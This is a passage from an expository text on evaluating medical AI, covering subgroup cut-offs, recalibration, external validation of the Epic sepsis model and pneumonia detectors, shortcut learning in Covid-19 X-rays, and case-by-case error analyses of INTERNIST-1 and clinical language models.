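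Some differences in treatment are correct. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy*, the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, should rise from 1,500 to 3,000 units if a patient weighs 100 kg instead of 50 kg. Sex should likewise change a list of diagnoses for pelvic pain, since only some patients can have an ectopic pregnancy.

Researchers can make a changed answer easier to interpret by choosing cases in which the patient's identity shouldn't matter. Clinicians wrote the cases for *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) so that the patient's sex gave no information about the diagnosis. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* collected 330 published cases and left out diseases that are much more common in one sex. However, this approach excludes the cases in which a model might exaggerate a real difference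 between groups.

Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black than in White Americans, so a program may reasonably take race into account. But *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which GPT-4 exaggerated this difference, making the patient Black 97% of the time when asked to describe a case. A model with this bias could overlook the disease in patients of other races.

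Homelessness can be a good reason to change a patient's care. A doctor might admit a homeless patient with pneumonia but send a patient with housing home to rest, so the higher admission rates that Omar and colleagues found for homeless patients may be partly reasonable. A psychiatric assessment for a sprained ankle is harder to justify. In a fair test, clinicians would say in advance which recommendations should change, and by how much.

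### Whether to equalise the errors

Developers can use a different cut-off for each group so that the system misses the same share of sick people in each. A low rate of disease in a group doesn't help the members who are sick, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a group shouldn't face more missed diagnoses merely because the disease is rarer in it.

The invented program with high and low scores finds 82.5% of the sick people in group A and 55% of those in group B. To reach 82.5% in group B too, doctors would have to investigate about 550 low scorers in that group to find 28 more sick people. These patients have a 5% risk of being sick, the same as the low scorers in group A, whom doctors would send home. This may be acceptable if the next step is a blood test, but not if it is surgery.

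The developer could instead equalise sensitivity by ignoring a third of the high scorers in group A. That would miss 55 more sick people in group A and help nobody in group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues question whether it is ethical to make a program worse for one group for the sake of equality.

Separate cut-offs for each group are also hard to set. Two sexes, five age bands and four racial categories make 40 combinations, and many would have too few sick patients to estimate a cut-off reliably. The program would also need each patient's race, which people may report differently at different times.

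It is usually better to look for the cause of a bias before changing the cut-off. In Obermeyer's case, a better label removed most of the bias without separate cut-offs. If the program reads one group's scans less accurately, more or better images from that group may help both its sick and its healthy patients, whereas changing the cut-off only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding the patient's group to CheXzero's text prompt, which reduced the gaps between groups for lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

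## Tests at other hospitals and at later dates

A program that works well at the hospital where it was tested may do worse at another, even if the study was sound. Hospitals differ in their patients, disease rates, machines, forms and treatment practices. The problem is older than neural networks. A program from Leeds for diagnosing abdominal pain also did worse abroad.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of these differences. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Patients are also harder to rank by risk when they are similar. When researchers tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on outside patients, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the fall came from those patients being more alike.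 Record-keeping varies even between colleagues. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from almost none to about 20%, depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians defined it differently.

Treatment habits matter most when a program uses doctors' decisions as inputs. If doctors at one hospital order a blood culture only when they strongly suspect an infection, the order itself is a sign of infection, but it is a much weaker sign at a hospital that orders one for every fever.

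### The same AUC with the wrong risks

In an invented example, a program gives patients a high, medium or low score for a disease. Its developers worked at hospital A, where 20% of patients have the disease. Hospital B, where 2% have it, then buys the program. At both hospitals, 60% of sick patients get a high score, 30% a medium one and 10% a low one. For healthy patients, the shares are 5%, 20% and 75%.

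| Score | Predicted risk | Hospital A: patients (sick) | Hospital B: patients (sick) | Actual risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 160 (120) | 61 (12) | 20% |
| Medium | 27% | 220 (60) | 202 (6) | 3% |
| Low | 3% | 620 (20) | 737 (2) | 0.3% |
| Total | | 1,000 (200) | 1,000 (20) | |

The AUC is 0.88 at both hospitals because it depends only on how the scores are distributed among sick and among healthy patients. The predicted risks are correct at A, but at B they add up to about 125 sick patients when there are only 20. If doctors investigate everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, meaning all the high and medium scorers, they investigate 380 people at A and find 180 sick ones, with about one false alarm per sick patient found. At B they investigate 263 people and find 18 sick ones, with nearly 14 false alarms per sick patient found.

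Recalibration corrects the predicted risks using local data. If only the disease rate has changed, one multiplication is enough:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease at B / odds of disease at A)

The odds of disease are 20 to 980 at B and 200 to 800 at A, so the predicted odds should be multiplied by the ratio of the two, 0.082. A predicted risk of 75% is odds of 3, which the multiplication reduces to 0.245, or a risk of 20%. The correction also gives the right values for the other two risks. Only the high scorers now have a predicted risk above 10%, so doctors investigate 61 people and find 12 who are sick. False alarms fall from 245 to 49, but the number of sick people missed rises from two to eight. This is an improvement if 10% is the risk at which an investigation becomes worthwhile.

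Recalibration can't improve the ranking, so finding 18 of the 20 sick people at B still means investigating 263 patients. If the scores had no connection with the disease at B, recalibration would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 2%. The program would then be perfectly calibrated but useless, and only retraining or replacing it would help.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new patients from both places and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

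| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that set. The pooled AUC was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If you pick one sick and one healthy patient at random from the pool, nearly three-quarters of the time the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

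A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The network ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within either of the hospitals it was trained on. The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because the pooled figure had been too high, not because the network was worse at reading Indiana's X-rays.

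A second experiment suggests that relying on which hospital an X-ray came from can also make a network worse at detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because the test there included only 39 pneumonia cases and the two confidence intervals overlap.

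Training a program for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

An external test also can't reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could pass the test everywhere and still miss untreated patients, the ones a doctor needs help finding.

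### How much performance usually drops

Zech's pooled network is an unusually clear case, and most reported drops are smaller. The 2022 review *Radiology artificial intelligence* compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction, and in 60 of the studies any drop was 10% or less. Another review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, found that performance fell for 80% of algorithms, and by more than 10% for 24%.

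These averages may be too favourable. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require external validation, researchers may report one favourable setting and leave out others. Even if the average drop is small, a hospital can't rule out a reduction as large as 44% at its own site.

Two reviews show similarly uneven results. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) did worse on outside data, often mainly in specificity. The specificity of one of them, a fracture detector, fell sharply on patients older than those in its training data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a model of patients' speech whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on other recordings, and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose slightly at another hospital, from 96.4% to 98.2%.

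### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, sells a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

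*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the study's cut-off, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the alarms were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

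Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from differences in method rather than from the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alarms that came after doctors had acted.

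The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital, in which the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

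The model's performance also varies between hospitals. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. Patel and colleagues also assessed other Epic models. They found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for the index of general deterioration, close to the company's figure of 0.80, but 0.76 for the end-of-life index, well below the company's 0.89.

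### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. They set the cut-off at each health system so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

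| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off needed (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the team counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test (AUC 0.80 to 0.90), so the first version's worst fault seems largely fixed.

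The cut-offs varied widely despite the local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have found fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and possibly far fewer. The model had its best AUC at MetroHealth, but its alarms were right less often there than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The 60% figure also excludes some sepsis patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model found about 42% of the hospital's cases.

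The reference standard may also favour the model somewhat. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, remained accurate in new places but had other problems. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for review, which can take ten weeks. The program could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

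Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Google's program rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, because nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

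The earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), could not have revealed the rejections because all 25,326 photographs it analysed from the Thai screening programme were gradable. The program also did well in the clinics when the photographs were good enough. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective Thai study of 7,651 patients, its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%.

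Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the program after it had screened more than 600,000 people. In a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. These figures slightly overstate the program's accuracy, because the team left out photographs on which its three specialists could not agree.

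The program could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, while the specialists could not grade 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the program rejected 32.5%. Overall, it rejected more photographs (947) than it flagged for moderate or worse retinopathy (674). Technicians could retake a bad picture, so not every rejection led to a referral, but a clinic that planned appointments only for flagged cases would need many more than it expected.

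The number of usable pictures depends partly on who takes them. MDedge describes a US study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer.

An AI system's measured sensitivity can change with the grading criteria, even when the images stay the same. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of criteria for retinopathy and 68% under another. A hospital that compares published sensitivities therefore needs to check that the studies used the same criteria.

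### Drift over time

Changes within a hospital over time can also make a model less accurate. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died but it predicted 7.6%, so its predictions had gone from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. Surgery had improved while the model's formula stayed the same. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

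Changes can also be sudden. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of admitting its first Covid-19 patient, after nurses complained of too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that Covid-19 patients may have triggered them, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

A program's predictions can turn out wrong because doctors act on them. If the program warns that a patient has a 40% risk of kidney failure and the doctors prevent the failure, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Updating the program with those records could then make it rate similar patients as low-risk.

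### Language models that change under the same name

All these tests rely on the program staying the same, but the Epic model has more than one version in use. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first, so an AUC for "the Epic sepsis model" means little without a version number.

Language models make the problem worse because most run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the underlying model, rewrite its hidden instructions or change the sources it searches without changing the product's name. Research systems change too. Microsoft's MAI-DxO ran on o3 in the 2025 preprint and on GPT-5 in the published study, and AMIE's special architecture helped much less once its developers moved it to a newer model.

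A published result may therefore describe a system that nobody can use any more. Good and bad results alike can go out of date, since a dangerous error found in last year's model may be gone from this year's. Newer models are usually better on average, but Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a medical program can make it worse.

A hospital can ask the supplier for a version that will not change, or run an open model on its own computers. Otherwise it needs to keep a private set of cases and rerun them after each change, as the MYCIN team recommended for rule bases. It should compare the answers case by case. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 cases right both before and after an update. If it has corrected ten old errors and made ten new ones, its score is unchanged, but doctors who had learned where it fails will not expect the new errors. A set of this size can also miss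 rare faults. If an update introduces a dangerous error in one answer out of 500, there is a 67% chance that none of the 200 cases will show it.

### Whether one external test is enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "externally valid", because a single test describes one place at one time. They give the example of a model for predicting Covid-19 deaths, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the expected range in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected range for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see fewer than a quarter of the deaths the model predicted, or almost twice as many.

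One recommendation is to test promising models at many sites, test them again locally before a hospital starts using them, and then monitor and update them. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proposes replacing external validation with local validation that each hospital repeats regularly. The version in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), objects that external validation has become the final test before use, because researchers rarely study whether a model is useful once it is running.

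The main difficulty with local validation is getting enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the less common outcome. A hospital where 4% of stays involve sepsis would reach 100 cases after 2,500 stays, which is manageable. A breast screening service would need to screen more than 13,000 women and then follow them for years. Small hospitals can't do this alone, so tests at many sites remain useful for them. They can at least learn from a study like the Covid-19 one how bad the result might be.

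Some monitoring takes much less work. A hospital can count how many patients a program flags each week without waiting for diagnoses. This count would quickly reveal a badly set cut-off, like those of Google's mammography program at two UK services. But a steady count doesn't show that the program is flagging the right people, so the hospital still has to compare a sample of the program's results with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

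Running a program silently, with its output hidden from doctors, also keeps its alarms from changing patients' treatment and therefore their outcomes. Silent testing is easiest before a hospital relies on the program. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

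## Case-by-case analysis of failures

Repairing a system requires knowing why it fails as well as how often. To find the causes, investigators collect the cases the system got wrong, and two or more experts independently record a cause for each one. If the same cause keeps coming up, the investigators treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input or the system.

Suppose a program missed 30 melanomas, and both experts attributed 20 of the misses to blurred photographs. Blur may not be the cause, since those melanomas might also have been unusually small. The investigators could test this by blurring photographs of melanomas that the program had found and checking whether it now missed them. Many published analyses omit this test.

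### INTERNIST-1 and the 1969 hospital cases

INTERNIST-1 was an expert system from the University of Pittsburgh that covered most of internal medicine. It had profiles of more than 500 diseases, each listing the findings that can occur with the disease. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings on its profile. It lost points for findings that it left unexplained and for expected findings that were absent. Once a disease led its nearest competitor by 90 points, the program diagnosed it. The program then set aside every finding on that disease's profile and started again on the rest, but it could not withdraw a diagnosis.

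Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-1 on published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital (*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, 1982). They chose cases from 1969 because they had not used any from that year during development. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses, nearly all confirmed by pathologists. They compared the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who discussed the cases at the conferences.

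| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses added | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program made 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the clinicians made 28 (65%) and the discussants made 35 (81%). Miller and colleagues judged its performance similar to that of the clinicians and inferior to that of the discussants.

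The choice of cases favored the program. The team reviewed 42 cases and rejected 23 because each had at least one major diagnosis for which the program had no profile, and which it was therefore certain to miss. This was reasonable for a study of the program's reasoning, but it excluded missing profiles, which may have been the most common cause of failure in practice.

The team then worked out why the program had gone wrong. Its most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy but does not result from it, so the program should have looked for another cause. It didn't because its disease profiles mixed the causes of a disease with its effects.

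*Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (Pople, 1982) gives a similar example. The program's profile for high pressure in the veins of the liver included vomiting blood. The pressure can explain the vomiting only if the patient has developed swollen veins in the gullet, but the program could not make one finding depend on the other.

The program also could not reason about anatomy. One patient had a mass pressing on the stomach. The program could not tell whether the pressure came from the pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis.

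It also could not take the timing of findings into account, because users entered them all as one undated list. If a disease normally starts with a fever and causes a rash a week later, a patient whose rash came first would have fitted the profile just as well.

Another weakness was that the program worked on one group of competing diseases at a time. Pople describes a patient with a fever, liver and kidney trouble, and recent contact with small wild animals. Most experienced doctors would have considered leptospirosis, an infection caught from animals, from the start. INTERNIST-1 began with narrower problems and could not assess the illness as a whole. Pople thought such false starts usually wasted time without leading to a wrong answer.

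Finally, the program could not explain its conclusions. In a published sample session, it listed the findings that fitted chronic active hepatitis and, after a few questions, printed the diagnosis. A doctor could see which findings it had counted, but it did not explain how the disease had produced them.

Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use, and that nobody should validate a program for clinical use on case conferences like these. Their account of its faults is fairly convincing because they could read the profiles and follow the scores. But they analysed their own program without independent raters, and they did not repair a fault and rerun the cases to see how many diagnostic errors it had caused.

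### Shortcuts in Covid-19 X-rays

Investigators have no profiles to read for an image classifier, so they have to find the causes of its errors by experiment. One possible cause is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training images but is not a sign of it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of pen marks on photographs of skin lesions. The metal markers that helped Zech's network recognise a hospital are another shortcut.

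In 2020 many developers trained Covid-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors the same way to see what the detectors learned. The X-rays of infected patients came from a collection of 408, taken mostly from journal articles and websites. Those of uninfected patients came from a US National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system can then "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

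The detectors did well on new X-rays from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team also trained detectors on the Spanish images, which seemed safer because infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. Those detectors did well on Spanish X-rays but poorly on the original collections.

A drop like this does not prove that a detector uses shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. One was that the network was so complex that it had picked up irrelevant details, but simpler networks did no better on outside images. Another was that the label meant something different in Spain, where it came from laboratory tests and some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. The team then counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, and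 the gap remained.

The team then used heat maps, also called saliency maps, to look for the source of the problem. These maps colour each part of an image by its influence on the program's score. To calculate them, the team compared each X-ray with a set of reference images and measured how the score varied as the pixel values changed from those of one image to those of the other. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the markers that show which side of the body is which.

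A second network learned to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to resemble those of infected patients, and vice versa. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors usually changed their answers on the redrawn images. This confirmed that the detectors used some of the altered features but did not show which ones.

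The team altered individual features of the X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, changing nothing else. The detector's odds that the uninfected patient had Covid-19 rose about a millionfold, and its odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of about 280. Pasting anything into an X-ray might change the score, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the uninfected patient's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the infected patient's score by more. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in infected patients' X-rays, multiplied the odds of Covid-19 by about 700.

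DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease. Half of the performance disappeared on outside images, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that worked on both sets of images, such as the patient's position. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts.

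### Why a heat map does not prove a cause

A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the program, but not which feature of that area mattered. If the map highlights the lungs, the program may have detected pneumonia, or it may have responded to the brightness of that area. A doctor who sees the map is likely to assume that the program detected pneumonia.

Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness, affect the whole picture, so no patch on a heat map would identify them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one type of shortcut. If a detector that responds only to sharpness can separate Covid-19 patients from other patients in a collection of images, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, and none in three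 collections that medical professionals had put together. Their test examines only the images, so it can't establish that a particular program uses the shortcut.

Heat maps are still useful for suggesting what to test. Without them, DeGrave and colleagues might not have thought of moving the shoulders. An investigator can also test a suspected shortcut by removing all the images that contain it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* reports that programs for finding collapsed lungs did worse when the researchers left out patients who already had a chest drain. Removing images gives weaker evidence than exchanging a marker, because patients without a drain may have smaller collapses that are harder to see.

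### Causes of language models' mistakes

An expert can read a language model's written reasoning and mark the step where it seems to go wrong, but experts don't always agree about errors. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* had three raters look for errors in notes that a language model had rewritten. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. Clear error categories probably help. *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini* developed its categories on 60 trial questions before two ophthalmologists independently classified the models' errors.

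In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) had four models diagnose 28 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage throughout the body. The models were right 82% to 93% of the time on the common disease but only 25% to 79% on the rare one. Two raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, independently looked for the causes of the wrong diagnoses. Their agreement was unusually good, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.94.

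Raters identified 61 errors in the rare-disease cases. In 21, a model ignored evidence against its diagnosis, such as a negative test. In nine, it noticed signs of the rare disease but still chose a more common one. INTERNIST-1's faults also reappeared, as the models attributed findings to the wrong cause nine times and failed to connect problems in different organs eight times. The high kappas show that the raters interpreted the answers in the same way, but the written reasoning may not be what led the models to those answers.

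Real patient records produce a different mix of errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b found prescribing problems in the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277. The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause.

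| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence despite uncertainty | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting a specialist |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart drugs that a frail woman of 80 had stopped |
| Misunderstanding of normal practice | 30 | Treating two tablets that made up one dose as a duplicate prescription |
| Factual error | 25 | Stating that a heart drug contained an opioid |
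| Right aim, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Invented facts were rare. The model made up the contents of a medicine five times, including three different false descriptions of the same heart drug. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, a study of nerve diseases, only five of GPT-4o's 69 errors were invented facts. GPT-4o misapplied true facts 19 times and relied too heavily on laboratory results or the patient's history 16 times.

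By contrast, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found that invention and omission were the main faults in the written reasoning of several older models. The difference may come partly from the study's definition of invention, which included any claim supported by neither the patient's record nor medical knowledge. A misapplied fact could therefore count as an invention.

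Missed dangers were also rare in the NHS study. The model missed a safety concern in nine cases, for example when a patient taking methotrexate had no prescription for the folic acid that should go with it. But the single clinician who graded the reviews could see the model's output and may have missed some of the same dangers, so the true number could be higher. An experienced clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none if someone had followed the advice. Normand and colleagues warn that this may not apply to emergency care, where a wrong decision can do harm much faster.

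The causes in the table are also hypotheses. The model received only coded entries, not the doctors' notes, and could not request more information. The notes might have explained why the 80-year-old woman had stopped her drugs. Rerunning the failed cases with the notes added would test whether the missing notes contributed to the mistakes. If most of the mistakes disappear, the input was as much at fault as the model's judgment.

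### Failure to ask for missing information

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case ran over three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before committing to a diagnosis and a plan.

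The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, when they could have asked for the genetic results that often decide the treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), which fits NOHARM's finding that most severe errors were omissions.

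The correlation does not prove that requesting too little information caused the wrong answers. A better model may have more medical knowledge and also request more information. The researchers could test for causation by giving each model the results it had not requested. If the model then reached the right diagnosis, the missing information had caused its error.

Braitsch and colleagues also concluded that models stuck with their initial diagnoses, but much of this pattern may be due to the questions getting harder. The reference answer became more specific in each round, so a model that had correctly diagnosed leukaemia later had to name the exact genetic type. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the third round, but 156 of the 307 that started out correct (51%) were no longer fully correct by then either.

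Inadequate investigation seems to matter much less in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), where a language model attributed 348 failures to poor hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too early and only 90 to inadequate investigations. But a model that settles too early also orders too few tests, so the same failure could fit either of the last two categories. Counts from studies that use different categories are therefore hard to compare.

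### Whether doctors and programs fail on the same patients

Some causes of doctors' errors don't affect programs. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* describes how Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic cases and separated organisational problems, such as poor communication, from errors in the doctor's knowledge, data collection or reasoning. Unlike a language model, a doctor can also make errors because of tiredness, but a model may change its answer when someone reorders the same facts.

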